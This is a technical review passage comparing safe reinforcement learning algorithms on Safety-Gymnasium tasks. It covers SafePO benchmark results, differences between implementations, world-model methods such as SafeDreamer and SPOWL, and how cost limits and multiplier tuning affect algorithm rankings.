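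## 2023: the Safety-Gymnasium comparison of many algorithms

The PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP papers each tested their own method on their own choice of tasks, and they sometimes reported conflicting results for the same algorithm on the same task. Ji and colleagues ran all three methods alongside CPO and four Lagrangian methods, using the same tasks and cost limit and code from one library. No method was clearly best. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often on the navigation tasks, but it earned very little reward in many of them. The paper also compares several implementations of the same algorithms, and some of the differences between implementations are larger than those between algorithms.

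### One library and 54 environments

The library, SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization), contains 16 algorithms. Ten take cost into account, eight for a single agent and two for several agents that share a body. The other six, including PPO, ignore cost. One of the eight single-agent methods is RCPO, a Lagrangian method that computes its policy updates with conjugate gradients, as TRPO does.

The 54 environments consist of 40 navigation tasks, six single-agent velocity tasks and eight multi-agent velocity tasks. The navigation tasks combine five robots (Point, Car, Doggo, Racecar and Ant) with Goal, Button, Push and Circle, each at levels 1 and 2. The cost limit was 25 throughout. Ji and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per update, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. The 2019 comparison used 30 or 60 episodes per update.

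Each trained policy was scored over ten evaluation runs. The number of training seeds is less clear. It is given as three in the comparison of implementations, but only as "multiple random seeds" in the full results table. If an episode's cost is a whole number, an average over n episodes must be a multiple of 1/n, so the average costs can help show how many episodes were used. On the eight Ant navigation tasks, 71 of the 72 average costs are multiples of 0.05. This suggests 20 evaluation episodes per score, which would fit two seeds with ten episodes each. Several of the Racecar averages fit 30 episodes instead.

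The tables have no error bars. If the standard deviation is 50, as assumed earlier for the 2019 batches, an average over 20 episodes is typically off by about 11, or nearly half the limit. Differences between training seeds would add to this error.

### Navigation: who met the limit, and at what return

The paper's main results table covers the 20 navigation tasks at level 1. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the cost limit on all of them, by factors from 1.3 to 33, so an algorithm must behave differently from PPO to meet the limit on any task. The counts and averages below come from that table, with return expressed as a fraction of PPO's return and cost as a multiple of the limit.

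| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit (of 20) | Within the limit with at least half of PPO's return | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| CUP | 11 | 3 | 0.31 | 1.58 |
| PCPO | 9 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| PID Lagrangian | 9 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| CPO | 8 | 3 | 0.59 | 1.32 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| RCPO | 7 | 4 | 0.55 | 1.33 |
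| FOCOPS | 7 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.66 |

The average return leaves out PointPush1, the pushing task with the misleading score of 5.30 (for RCPO).

PPO-Lagrangian is the only method whose average cost is below the limit. However, in six of its 14 successes its return was less than a tenth of PPO's, and on RacecarPush1 its return was negative. If a success also requires at least half of PPO's return, TRPO-Lagrangian leads with five tasks and PPO-Lagrangian has three, all Circle tasks. But three of TRPO-Lagrangian's five successes are Push tasks, where PPO's low returns (never above 1.13 at level 1) distort the ratios.

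No method succeeded on the Button tasks. Of the 40 combinations of eight methods and five robots, 13 stayed within the limit, but none of those 13 earned more than 10% of PPO's return.

Constrained methods made some progress with Doggo, where none had earned much reward within this limit in 2019. On DoggoGoal1 in the newer suite, CPO earned 30% of PPO's return at half the permitted cost, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 18% at about 70% of the permitted cost. On DoggoCircle1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 77% of PPO's return, also within the limit. The newer suite's different physics may partly explain the improvement.

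Of the 160 cost scores (eight methods on 20 tasks), 34 are also within 20% of the limit, so a few more evaluation episodes could change whether the method meets it. If a cost up to 10% over the limit counted as meeting it, TRPO-Lagrangian would meet the limit on 11 tasks instead of 8 and CPO on 10 instead of 8, while PPO-Lagrangian would stay at 14.

PPO-Lagrangian's lead over TRPO-Lagrangian disappears at level 2, which has more hazards. Each met the limit on 11 of the 20 level-2 tasks, compared with nine for FOCOPS, eight for PCPO, seven for CPO and six for CUP. Returns on most of the harder tasks were very low. The best constrained agent had a return of 3.55 on CarGoal2, against 31.59 for PPO, and 6.27 on AntGoal2, against 86.14 for PPO. The best constrained agent exceeded the limit on both tasks.

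Ji and colleagues also conclude that the second-order algorithms (TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, CPO and PCPO), which use the matrix H from CPO's update, do better on navigation. The first three earned clearly more than the rest, but PCPO did not. Ji and colleagues also say that second-order methods have fewer and smoother cost violations, but the final costs don't show fewer violations. On the level 1 tasks, the four second-order methods met the limit 32 times in 80, and the four first-order methods met it 41 times.

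### An odd split on two Circle tasks

On PointCircle1, unconstrained PPO had a return of 54.6, and PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP had returns of 45 to 47. PCPO had 72.8, and the other four methods had between 90 and 94. The split was nearly the same on CarCircle1, where PPO and the same three methods had returns of 17 to 22 and the rest had 31 to 38.

PPO is unconstrained, so its return should not be so much lower than the returns of constrained agents. The base algorithm doesn't explain the gap, because SafePO's PID Lagrangian method uses the same policy-update settings as PPO and had the highest return on PointCircle1.

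The lower-scoring runs may have used shorter episodes. Halving the episode length would roughly halve the return and make the cost limit of 25 much easier to meet. The costs are consistent with this explanation, since PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP all finished between 0.62 and 1.12 times the limit on these two tasks, while every other constrained method was at least 35% over. But an agent that drives more slowly would also earn less and cross the boundary less often, and the published scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

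Without those two tasks, PPO-Lagrangian still meets the limit most often, on 12 of 18 tasks, followed by CUP on 10 and PCPO and PID Lagrangian on 9 each.

### Velocity tasks are much easier to keep safe

Constrained methods met the limit in 44 of 48 cases (92%) in the velocity tasks and in 73 of 160 (46%) in level 1 navigation.

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit (of 6) | Average return | Average cost |
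|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | 6 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| CUP | 6 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| CPO | 6 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| RCPO | 6 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| PCPO | 6 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained algorithms keep their average cost within the limit on velocity tasks. This is true of the averages over the six tasks, though only barely for TRPO-Lagrangian, but some algorithms exceeded the limit on individual tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian had 2.38 times the permitted cost on Humanoid, or about 60 unsafe steps per episode, and was 1% over the limit on HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian was 11% over and FOCOPS 30%.

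They also call the differences in reward between the algorithms negligible. That is fair for Humanoid, where returns ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, but returns ranged from 0.47 to 0.91 on Swimmer and from 0.27 to 0.51 on Walker2d.

FOCOPS and CUP led on speed-limit tasks in their own papers, but not in the Safety-Gymnasium comparison. Of its six velocity tasks, PID Lagrangian had the highest return on three, CUP on two by tiny margins, and FOCOPS on none. The earlier tests defined the speed cost differently, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

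Ji and colleagues link the difficulty of navigation to randomness. Because the layout changes every episode, an agent's cost depends partly on chance, which makes the estimates used for the multiplier or the projection noisier. This explanation is plausible, but navigation agents also have to interpret lidar readings and plan a route, which velocity agents do not. No experiment in the paper varies the randomness alone.

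A paper that reports only velocity tasks can therefore make almost any of these algorithms look safe. This also weakens the earlier evidence for FOCOPS and CUP.

### Steady during training, over the limit at the end

Two of the paper's conclusions concern behaviour during training, which the tables of final scores don't show. Ji and colleagues base both on a chart that sorts episode costs in the 46 single-agent tasks into bands from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe".

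The paper's first conclusion is that Lagrangian methods oscillate more than projection methods, which in its classification include CPO. PPO-Lagrangian's costs fell into both extreme bands more often, while CPO's stayed closer to the limit. This agrees with the 2017 experiments and with the swings that Stooke and colleagues traced to the multiplier update in 2020.

The chart is less informative about the cause, because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO differ in their whole policy update, not just in how they set the weight on cost. TRPO-Lagrangian would be a closer match for CPO, but the paper doesn't discuss it separately. The label "projection method" also covers FOCOPS and CUP, whose multipliers accumulate past violations as they do in Lagrangian methods.

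An agent's cost can also stay close to the limit without falling below it. If one agent's cost stays between 30 and 35 throughout training, while another's swings between 5 and 60 and finishes at 20, the first is steadier, but only the second meets the limit at the end. Something like this seems to have happened with CPO, which finished within the limit on eight of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian. Overall, the two kinds of method met the limit about equally often at the end of training. CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP did so in 35 of 80 cases, and the four Lagrangian methods in 38 of 80.

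The second conclusion is that PID control reduces unsafe episodes. Ji and colleagues report that PID Lagrangian entered the "Strongly Unsafe" band less often than PPO-Lagrangian and earned similar reward. The final scores on velocity tasks are consistent with this, since PID Lagrangian had a lower average cost and a higher average return.

The final scores on the navigation tasks, however, favor PPO-Lagrangian over PID Lagrangian. At level 1, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 tasks and its average cost was 0.84 times the limit, while PID Lagrangian met the limit on nine tasks and averaged 1.20 times. PPO-Lagrangian also met the limit more often at level 2. The two methods' returns were not always similar either. On CarGoal1, PID Lagrangian earned 3% of PPO's return at 2.47 times the permitted cost, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 43% at 0.39 times. An agent can have fewer extreme episodes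 during training and still finish over the limit, so the chart and the table don't necessarily conflict. But these results give a user who plans to deploy the final policy little reason to choose PID Lagrangian for these navigation tasks.

The gains may be part of the problem. SafePO used the same gains for every task, 0.1 for the proportional term and 0.01 for each of the other two. The main 2020 experiments used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. If the two programs measure cost on the same scale, SafePO's damping was considerably weaker. Ji and colleagues warn that too small a proportional gain makes the multiplier respond slowly, but they report no runs with other values.

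The multi-agent results are similar to those for single agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, the multi-agent counterparts of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, met the cost limit on seven and four of the eight multi-agent velocity tasks, respectively. MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on the two-agent Swimmer, with a cost of 59.73. The appendix includes that task but the paper's summary table does not, so MAPPO-Lagrangian meets the limit on every multi-agent task in the table.

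### The same algorithm in different code

To check SafePO, Ji and colleagues ran other implementations of four of its algorithms on four navigation tasks and the six velocity tasks. These implementations came from the code that OpenAI released with the 2019 comparison, an independent library called RL-Safety-Algorithms, and, for FOCOPS, the original authors' code. The table gives final costs on the navigation tasks as multiples of the limit.

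| Algorithm | Code | CarButton1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| CPO | OpenAI | 3.65 | 2.49 | 3.01 | 1.99 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 3.30 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.05 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | OpenAI | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
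| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.47 | 0.39 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | OpenAI | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| FOCOPS | Original | 6.02 | 2.45 | 3.74 | 1.53 |

CPO exceeded the limit in all 12 of its runs in this table, which is good evidence that its failure in 2019 was not caused by a bug in OpenAI's program. But the overshoot was smaller this time. SafePO's CPO was 10% to 75% over the limit, while OpenAI's was 99% to 265% over.

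The table also helps explain why the 2023 results lack the sharp contrast of 2019. With OpenAI's code, the two Lagrangian methods met the limit in seven of eight cases, while CPO's costs were two to nearly four times the limit, much as Ray and colleagues found. With SafePO, CPO's costs are lower and TRPO-Lagrangian's are mostly higher, so the two are close. Over all 20 level 1 navigation tasks, SafePO's CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian have the same number of successes and similar average costs. The difference between CPO and Lagrangian methods seems real on these four tasks, but its size depends heavily on the implementation.

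Returns also vary with the code. On the Humanoid velocity task, SafePO's implementation of PPO-Lagrangian reached 72% of PPO's return, and OpenAI's reached 7%. All eight constrained algorithms in SafePO reached between 64% and 73% on that task, so changing the code made far more difference than changing the algorithm.

Code seems to do best on the kind of task it was written for. OpenAI wrote its code for Safety Gym's navigation tasks, where its Lagrangian methods were safer than SafePO's. FOCOPS was developed mainly on speed-limit tasks, and its original code met the cost limit on all six velocity tasks but on none of the four navigation tasks. On CarButton1 it reached 53% of PPO's return, compared with 4% for SafePO's version, but its cost was six times the limit.

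Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the other implementations. They summarise each implementation by dividing its average return by its average cost over the ten tasks, which is a poor measure for a problem with a cost limit. An agent with a return of 0.4 and a cost of 0.25 scores 1.6, while one with a return of 0.8 and a cost of 1.0 scores only 0.8, though both are safe and the second earns twice the return. SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian scores 0.51 on this measure and the RL-Safety-Algorithms version scores 0.46, but SafePO's version met the limit on five of the ten tasks and the RL-Safety-Algorithms version met it on eight.

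Any weakness in SafePO can also carry over into later papers that use it. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for hard safety constraints, keeps SafePO's default settings and its small network with two layers of 64 units, but sets the cost limit to 0 instead of 25. When several papers take their baselines from one library, their agreement about those baselines is weaker evidence than agreement between independent implementations.

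Small gaps between algorithms in the 2023 results are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. Replacing SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian with the RL-Safety-Algorithms version on just the four tasks above would raise the algorithm's count from eight successes to 11. Six of the eight algorithms have between seven and nine, so their order could easily change with different code. PPO-Lagrangian's 14 is stronger evidence, since OpenAI's version would raise it to 16, but its lead is confined to level 1. Some of the variation between programs may be noise from the small number of seeds and evaluation episodes, but that would make the ranking no more reliable.

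## World models and the cost incurred while learning

The algorithms in the 2019 comparison collect a batch of episodes, update the policy and then discard the batch. Ray and colleagues argued that this limits how safe training can be, because such an algorithm has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Once an agent mostly avoids hazards, its new batches contain few unsafe steps, so it has little data from which to learn to keep avoiding them. Ray and colleagues therefore saw particular promise in methods that store past experience and methods that learn a model of the environment.

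Later work lets us test this forecast. The relevant measure is the cost rate (the share of all training steps that were unsafe) or the total number of unsafe steps, not the final cost.

### Practising inside a learned model

A world model is a neural network trained to predict what happens next. One part compresses a camera image or set of sensor readings into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action, and others predict the reward and cost. The agent can then start from a stored observation and generate imaginary episodes without moving the robot. If the model has learned to recognize hazards and predict their cost, the agent can drive into them thousands of times in these episodes.

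The algorithm can apply the cost limit to these predictions in one of two ways. It can train a policy on imagined episodes with a Lagrange multiplier on predicted cost, or it can plan by trying out many action sequences in the model before each move and rejecting those with too much predicted cost.

A world model's weakness is that it has to learn about hazards from real data. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes a basic conflict in which the agent must visit unsafe states to build an accurate model, but must already know about those states to avoid them perfectly. In a maze task with a simulated ant, reported in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned cost model identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states after 30,000 steps, so an agent that trusted it then would have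 treated most hazards as safe. The model needed about 500,000 steps to become competent.

### LAMBDA: hopeful about reward, cautious about cost

LAMBDA, which Yarden As and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, accounts for uncertainty by keeping a probability distribution over world models and sampling several of them. For each policy, it uses an optimistic estimate of reward and a pessimistic estimate of cost.

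Suppose five sampled models predict episode costs of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 30 for the same policy. Their average of 18.8 is under a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses the pessimistic estimate of 30 and treats the policy as unsafe. If the models predict returns between 8 and 12, it uses 12, which encourages the agent to explore where the predictions differ. With more training data, the predictions should get closer together, and both estimates should move towards the average.

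Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on Safety Gym with camera images as input, for 1 to 2 million steps. Its final costs were below the limit of 25, but it failed on PointPush1. Its normalised cost rate, the measure Ray and colleagues preferred, was 0.466, compared with 0.399 and 0.407 for the two model-free Lagrangian baselines, so by that measure it was slightly less safe during training.

At these cost rates, however, a LAMBDA run of 1 to 2 million steps would have roughly an eighth to a quarter as many unsafe steps in total as a Lagrangian run of 10 million, the training length of the 2019 Point and Car agents. The model seems to reduce harm mainly by shortening training. The LAMBDA paper leaves safety during learning as an open problem.

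### SafeDreamer's planner and multipliers

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added cost limits to DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model algorithm. They built three variants.

The first, OSRP, plans before every action. It samples about 500 sequences of 15 actions, predicts the outcome of each and projects its cost to a full episode:

projected cost = (predicted cost over H steps / H) × L

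Here H is 15 and L is the episode length. OSRP keeps the sequences whose projected cost is below the limit and ranks them by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all of them by cost instead. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones, repeats this for six rounds, carries out one action and starts again.

OSRP-Lag adds a PID-controlled multiplier, λ. It ranks the sequences that pass by reward minus λ times estimated cost, which includes predicted cost beyond the 15 steps. The real cost of each episode sets λ, so the multiplier can respond if the model underestimates danger.

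BSRP-Lag plans in the background by training a policy on imagined 15-step rollouts, so it can act quickly without a search. However, it adjusts its multiplier λ using imagined cost. If the model consistently predicts too little cost, the real cost could stay above the limit without raising λ. Achiam suspected a similar problem with CPO's estimates.

Huang and colleagues tested these variants on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera input: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. They ran each experiment five times and compared the results after 2 million steps. The baselines included LAMBDA, unconstrained DreamerV3 and a planner that used the real simulator as its model. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward while incurring almost no cost.

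Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from 25 to 2, so the 94.3% figure reflects how well each algorithm handles a much stricter limit than the one LAMBDA was developed for. The figure also describes trained policies. Huang and colleagues write that SafeDreamer behaved safely from the beginning of training, but their main claim of nearly zero cost is explicitly about final performance.

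### What "nearly zero" means

In the camera tasks, SafeDreamer's cost limit was 2 per episode, or 0.2% of 1,000 steps. Huang and colleagues did not use zero because a learned cost model rarely predicts exactly zero, even in a safe place. If it predicts 0.001 per step, the projected cost of a 1,000-step episode is 1, and a planner with a limit of zero would reject every sequence. With a limit of 2, the planner tolerates such small errors but still rejects almost any visible collision, since one certain collision in a 15-step sequence gives a projected cost of about 67.

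BSRP-Lag could work with a cost limit of zero on some tasks, though it needed more data. On FormulaOne, a racetrack task with camera input, its final cost averaged 0.43 per episode, compared with 56.36 for DreamerV3, and its return was 79% of DreamerV3's. An average of 0.43 means that unsafe events still happened.

Episodes begin in a safe place, so an agent could also have met the cost limit by not moving. SafeDreamer's results are impressive because it earned reward while keeping cost low.

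### Different cameras and sensor readings

SafeDreamer's scores cannot be compared directly with those in the 2019 and 2023 tables. Huang and colleagues gave the agent both a forward and a rear camera view, which is more information than Safety Gym's original camera setup provides. For the two tasks with numerical sensor readings, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, they changed the state representation to make it easier for a model to learn. They also gave the model-free baselines larger networks, with four layers of 512 units instead of two layers of 64. The baselines had a cost limit of 2, as did SafeDreamer on the camera tasks, but SafeDreamer's limit on the two sensor tasks was zero.

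All the algorithms in the paper used the same camera setup and state representation, so comparing them is still fair in this respect. But SafeDreamer's cost of 1 is not directly comparable with PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 25 in an older table, because the two agents had different information and different targets.

On the tasks with sensor readings, SafeDreamer calculated cost from the observation that its model reconstructed, without using the learned cost model. This seems to require a rule, supplied in advance, for which observations count as unsafe. An agent with such a rule only has to learn how its environment changes. It doesn't need unsafe experience to find out what is unsafe, which avoids part of the problem Ray and colleagues raised.

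The choice of observations may have a large effect on scores. In Huang and colleagues' tests, SafeDreamer beat the model-free methods on CarGoal1 in both reward and cost. When Latyshev and colleagues ran it on CarGoal1 with lidar and the robot's own motion sensors, it incurred no cost, but its return was only 6.6, against 21.6 for CPO. The different observations are one plausible reason, though the two papers also differ in training length and in the baselines' cost limits.

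*PIGDreamer* (2025) trains a second world model with privileged information, meaning facts about the environment that the agent's own sensors do not provide. A developer training on a physical robot might not have this information. Adding the second world model increased average training time per task from SafeDreamer's 27.5 hours to 33.7, or by 22.4%.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the constraint

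A world model does not make an agent safe by itself. DreamerV3 had high costs wherever Huang and colleagues ran it without a constraint. On a car-racing task in which skidding was unsafe, it had a return of 775 and a cost of 580. Adding a constraint, as in BSRP-Lag, reduced the cost to 0.04 and the return only to 763.

Even a perfect model does not guarantee safety when the planning horizon is short. A planner that used the real simulator as its model struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, where obstacles move. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the planner having no estimate of cost beyond its horizon. The planner also considered only 150 action sequences, so a larger search might have helped.

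The constraint works poorly with a bad model, however. SafeDreamer's model normally learns to reconstruct its camera images. When Huang and colleagues removed that training objective on PointGoal1, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall, even though the constraint remained in place. A larger latent state reduced cost on PointGoal2. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost model also helped, probably because such steps are rare in the data. Lowering the cost limit brought cost closer to zero but tended to reduce reward.

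These ablations cover one or two tasks each and don't measure how much of the gain comes from each component. They suggest that the constraint makes the agent avoid the danger it predicts, and that the world model determines whether the agent can predict that danger and still find a way to the goal.

Reconstruction is not important for every world model. Latyshev and colleagues' algorithm, SPOWL, predicts latent states, rewards and costs without reconstructing observations. Adding reconstruction did not improve its safety and clearly reduced its reward. SPOWL uses lidar, so it may have less need to learn to pick hazards out of an image.

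### Cost during training at equal length

SPOWL's experiments test the 2019 forecast most directly, because they include cost rates for several kinds of algorithm after the same 5 million steps. SPOWL combines a planner that looks three steps ahead with a policy trained using a multiplier. It uses the planner's action only if the predicted reward is at least as high as for the policy's action and the predicted cost is no higher.

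The table shows the published results averaged over seven tasks: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1, CarGoal1, DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1. Returns are given as fractions of the return of TD-MPC2, the unconstrained world-model algorithm that SPOWL is built on.

| Algorithm (cost limit) | Return | Final cost | Unsafe share of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 (none) | 1.00 | 80.5 | 8.0% |
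| SPOWL (near zero) | 0.70 | 2.4 | 2.1% |
| SafeDreamer (near zero) | 0.21 | 2.6 | 1.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian (2) | 0.08 | 19.2 | 2.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian (25) | 0.22 | 26.7 | 4.2% |
| CPO (25) | 0.23 | 18.7 | 3.2% |
| CVPO (25) | 0.30 | 28.7 | 3.6% |

On all seven tasks, SPOWL had a higher return and a lower cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian with the usual cost limit of 25, and its final costs were all below 6. This meets the standard that Ray and colleagues set for progress, at least over 5 million steps. On DoggoGoal1, where the Lagrangian methods had failed to learn to walk safely in 2019, SPOWL had a return of 19.0 and a cost of 0.3.

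However, part of the reduction in unsafe steps comes from the stricter limit. Lowering PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 2 cut its share of unsafe steps from 4.2% to 2.6%, close to SPOWL's 2.1%. The world model more clearly helped SPOWL learn the tasks under the strict limit, where PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward.

The forecast about stored experience has less support. CVPO reuses old data but has no world model, and its cost rate was between those of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian under the same cost limit.

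SafeDreamer's results are hard to interpret. The method had the lowest cost rate but earned little reward, and on AntGoal1 it could not collect data properly because episodes sometimes ended before the 16 steps it requires. Latyshev and colleagues also write that model-free methods learned successfully on DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, but in their table all of those methods had a return of zero on DoggoGoal1, and none exceeded 5.1 on AntGoal1, where TD-MPC2 reached 61.0.

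Even SPOWL took many unsafe steps while it learned. On PointGoal2, its final cost was 4.8, but 2.8% of its training steps were unsafe, or about 140,000 in one run. On four of the seven tasks, its cost rate exceeded 2.5%, which corresponds to the usual limit of 25. Latyshev and colleagues name early violations as the most notable remaining problem.

Newer work tries to avoid unsafe steps during training by training the policy entirely inside a learned world model. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for robot policies that take camera images and written instructions, with a Lagrangian constraint on predicted cost. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents trained only in a learned simulator took no unsafe steps during training, while a model-free agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe, before its return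 peaked. That zero covers only policy training. If the simulator's training data came from a real robot, any unsafe steps taken to collect it should also be counted.

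## How cost limits, tuning and seeds change the ranking

The 2019 and 2023 comparisons set the same cost limit of 25 in every environment and trained each algorithm with only a few seeds. A different limit could have changed their results. In the SPOWL experiments, lowering PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 2 cut its return by nearly two-thirds. Two larger studies test how far rankings depend on such choices. Spoor and colleagues varied the multiplier and the cost limit on Safety-Gymnasium, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods on a much faster suite of related tasks. Neither found an algorithm that was best throughout.

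### Return as a function of cost

Spoor and colleagues first switched off automatic updates to the multiplier λ and trained PPO with 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, using ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run. Four of the tasks were level 1 navigation with the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and four were velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). They then chose two cost limits per task and, again with ten seeds, compared three ways of setting λ: a fixed value chosen from the first experiment, the basic update and PID control. The two experiments took 2,480 runs in total.

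Plotting return against cost for the 25 multipliers gives a curve that estimates the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both return and cost. The solution to the constrained problem is the point on this frontier at the chosen cost limit.

The slope of the curve, dR/dC, is the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would bring. Where the curve is steep, a slightly stricter limit takes away a lot of return, and where it is flat, the same change makes little difference. An agent that maximises R − λC should settle where the slope equals λ, because any further cost would bring in less than λ per unit. (Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients, as in the 2020 PID work, so their values of λ are not slopes in the original units.)

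The curves have very different shapes. PointButton1's has a roughly constant slope, while Hopper's is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. The fixed multiplier chosen for a cost limit of 25 also ranged from 0.73 on PointPush1 to 4.33 on PointButton1. This supports Ray and colleagues' argument against choosing a penalty in advance.

A fixed multiplier can produce a cost far from the limit even when the curve is known. On PointButton1, the value chosen for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of 14.11. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing they applied to the curve. The curve's shape may also have contributed, since a nearly straight curve has almost the same slope at many different costs, and λ then does little to determine which cost results.

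These curves show what PPO achieved, and another algorithm may be able to do better. In a smaller test on PointCircle1, Spoor and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and found a different shape and a worse trade-off.

### PointGoal1 at two limits

PointGoal1 shows how much a verdict can depend on the limit:

| Method | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
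|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 5.80 | 8.49 | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| Basic update | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.83 | 25.52 |
| PID | 22.34 | 27.47 | 24.73 | 30.84 |

At a cost limit of 10, PID's return was more than three times that of the basic update, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. The basic update was the best of the methods that met the limit. At a limit of 25, PID, the basic update and the fixed multiplier all finished above the limit, so none of them counts as safe. However, the basic update was only 2% over, and the fixed multiplier's excess was small enough that it could be due to chance.

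Under the stricter limit, the basic update's return fell from 22.83 to 6.62, a 71% drop, while its unsafe steps fell from 25.52 to 9.06 per episode. It therefore lost about one unit of return for each unsafe step removed.

PID's cost fell by only 3.4 when the limit fell by 15, so the controller was hardly responding to the limit. Its settings may explain why. Spoor and colleagues used a single set of gains, 0.0001 for both the proportional and integral terms and zero for the derivative term. With cost 17 above the limit, the integral term adds about 0.0017 to λ at each update. Over the run's 1,750 updates that comes to about 3, on top of a starting value of 1. The fixed multiplier for this limit was 4.67, so PID may simply not have had time to get there. (Cost was probably higher early in training, so this is a rough estimate.)

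The basic update's learning rate was 0.035, 350 times PID's integral gain. The proportional gain was thousands of times smaller than the 0.25 and 1 used in the main 2020 experiments, though the two programs may scale cost differently. With so little proportional control, the test mostly compares a fast running total with a slow one. Spoor and colleagues describe their gains as the most common practical choice and list testing only one configuration as a limitation. Their results are a reason for caution about those gains but weak evidence about PID control in general.

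### The better update changes with the limit

The table gives the results for all eight tasks, with return first and cost second.

| Task (stricter and looser limit) | Basic, stricter | PID, stricter | Basic, looser | PID, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 (10, 25) | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 (10, 25) | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
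| PointButton1 (10, 25) | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| PointPush1 (10, 25) | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper (25, 400) | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
| Walker2d (25, 400) | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |
| HalfCheetah (25, 400) | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant (25, 400) | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

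If the winner is the update with the higher return among those that meet the cost limit, the basic update wins eight of the 16 comparisons and PID wins seven, with no winner on PointGoal1 at a limit of 25. The winner changes with the limit on five of the eight tasks. The basic update wins all four navigation tasks at the stricter limit, but PID wins three of them at the looser limit, so the ranking in a paper that tested only one limit would depend on which one it used.

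Some of these reversals are too small to mean much. On Hopper at a limit of 400, PID leads by 30 points of return, but the standard deviation between seeds is about 150. The basic update has a clearer advantage in meeting the limit, which it did in 12 of 16 cases, compared with nine for PID. If costs up to 10% over the limit also count, the totals are 15 for the basic update and 12 for PID.

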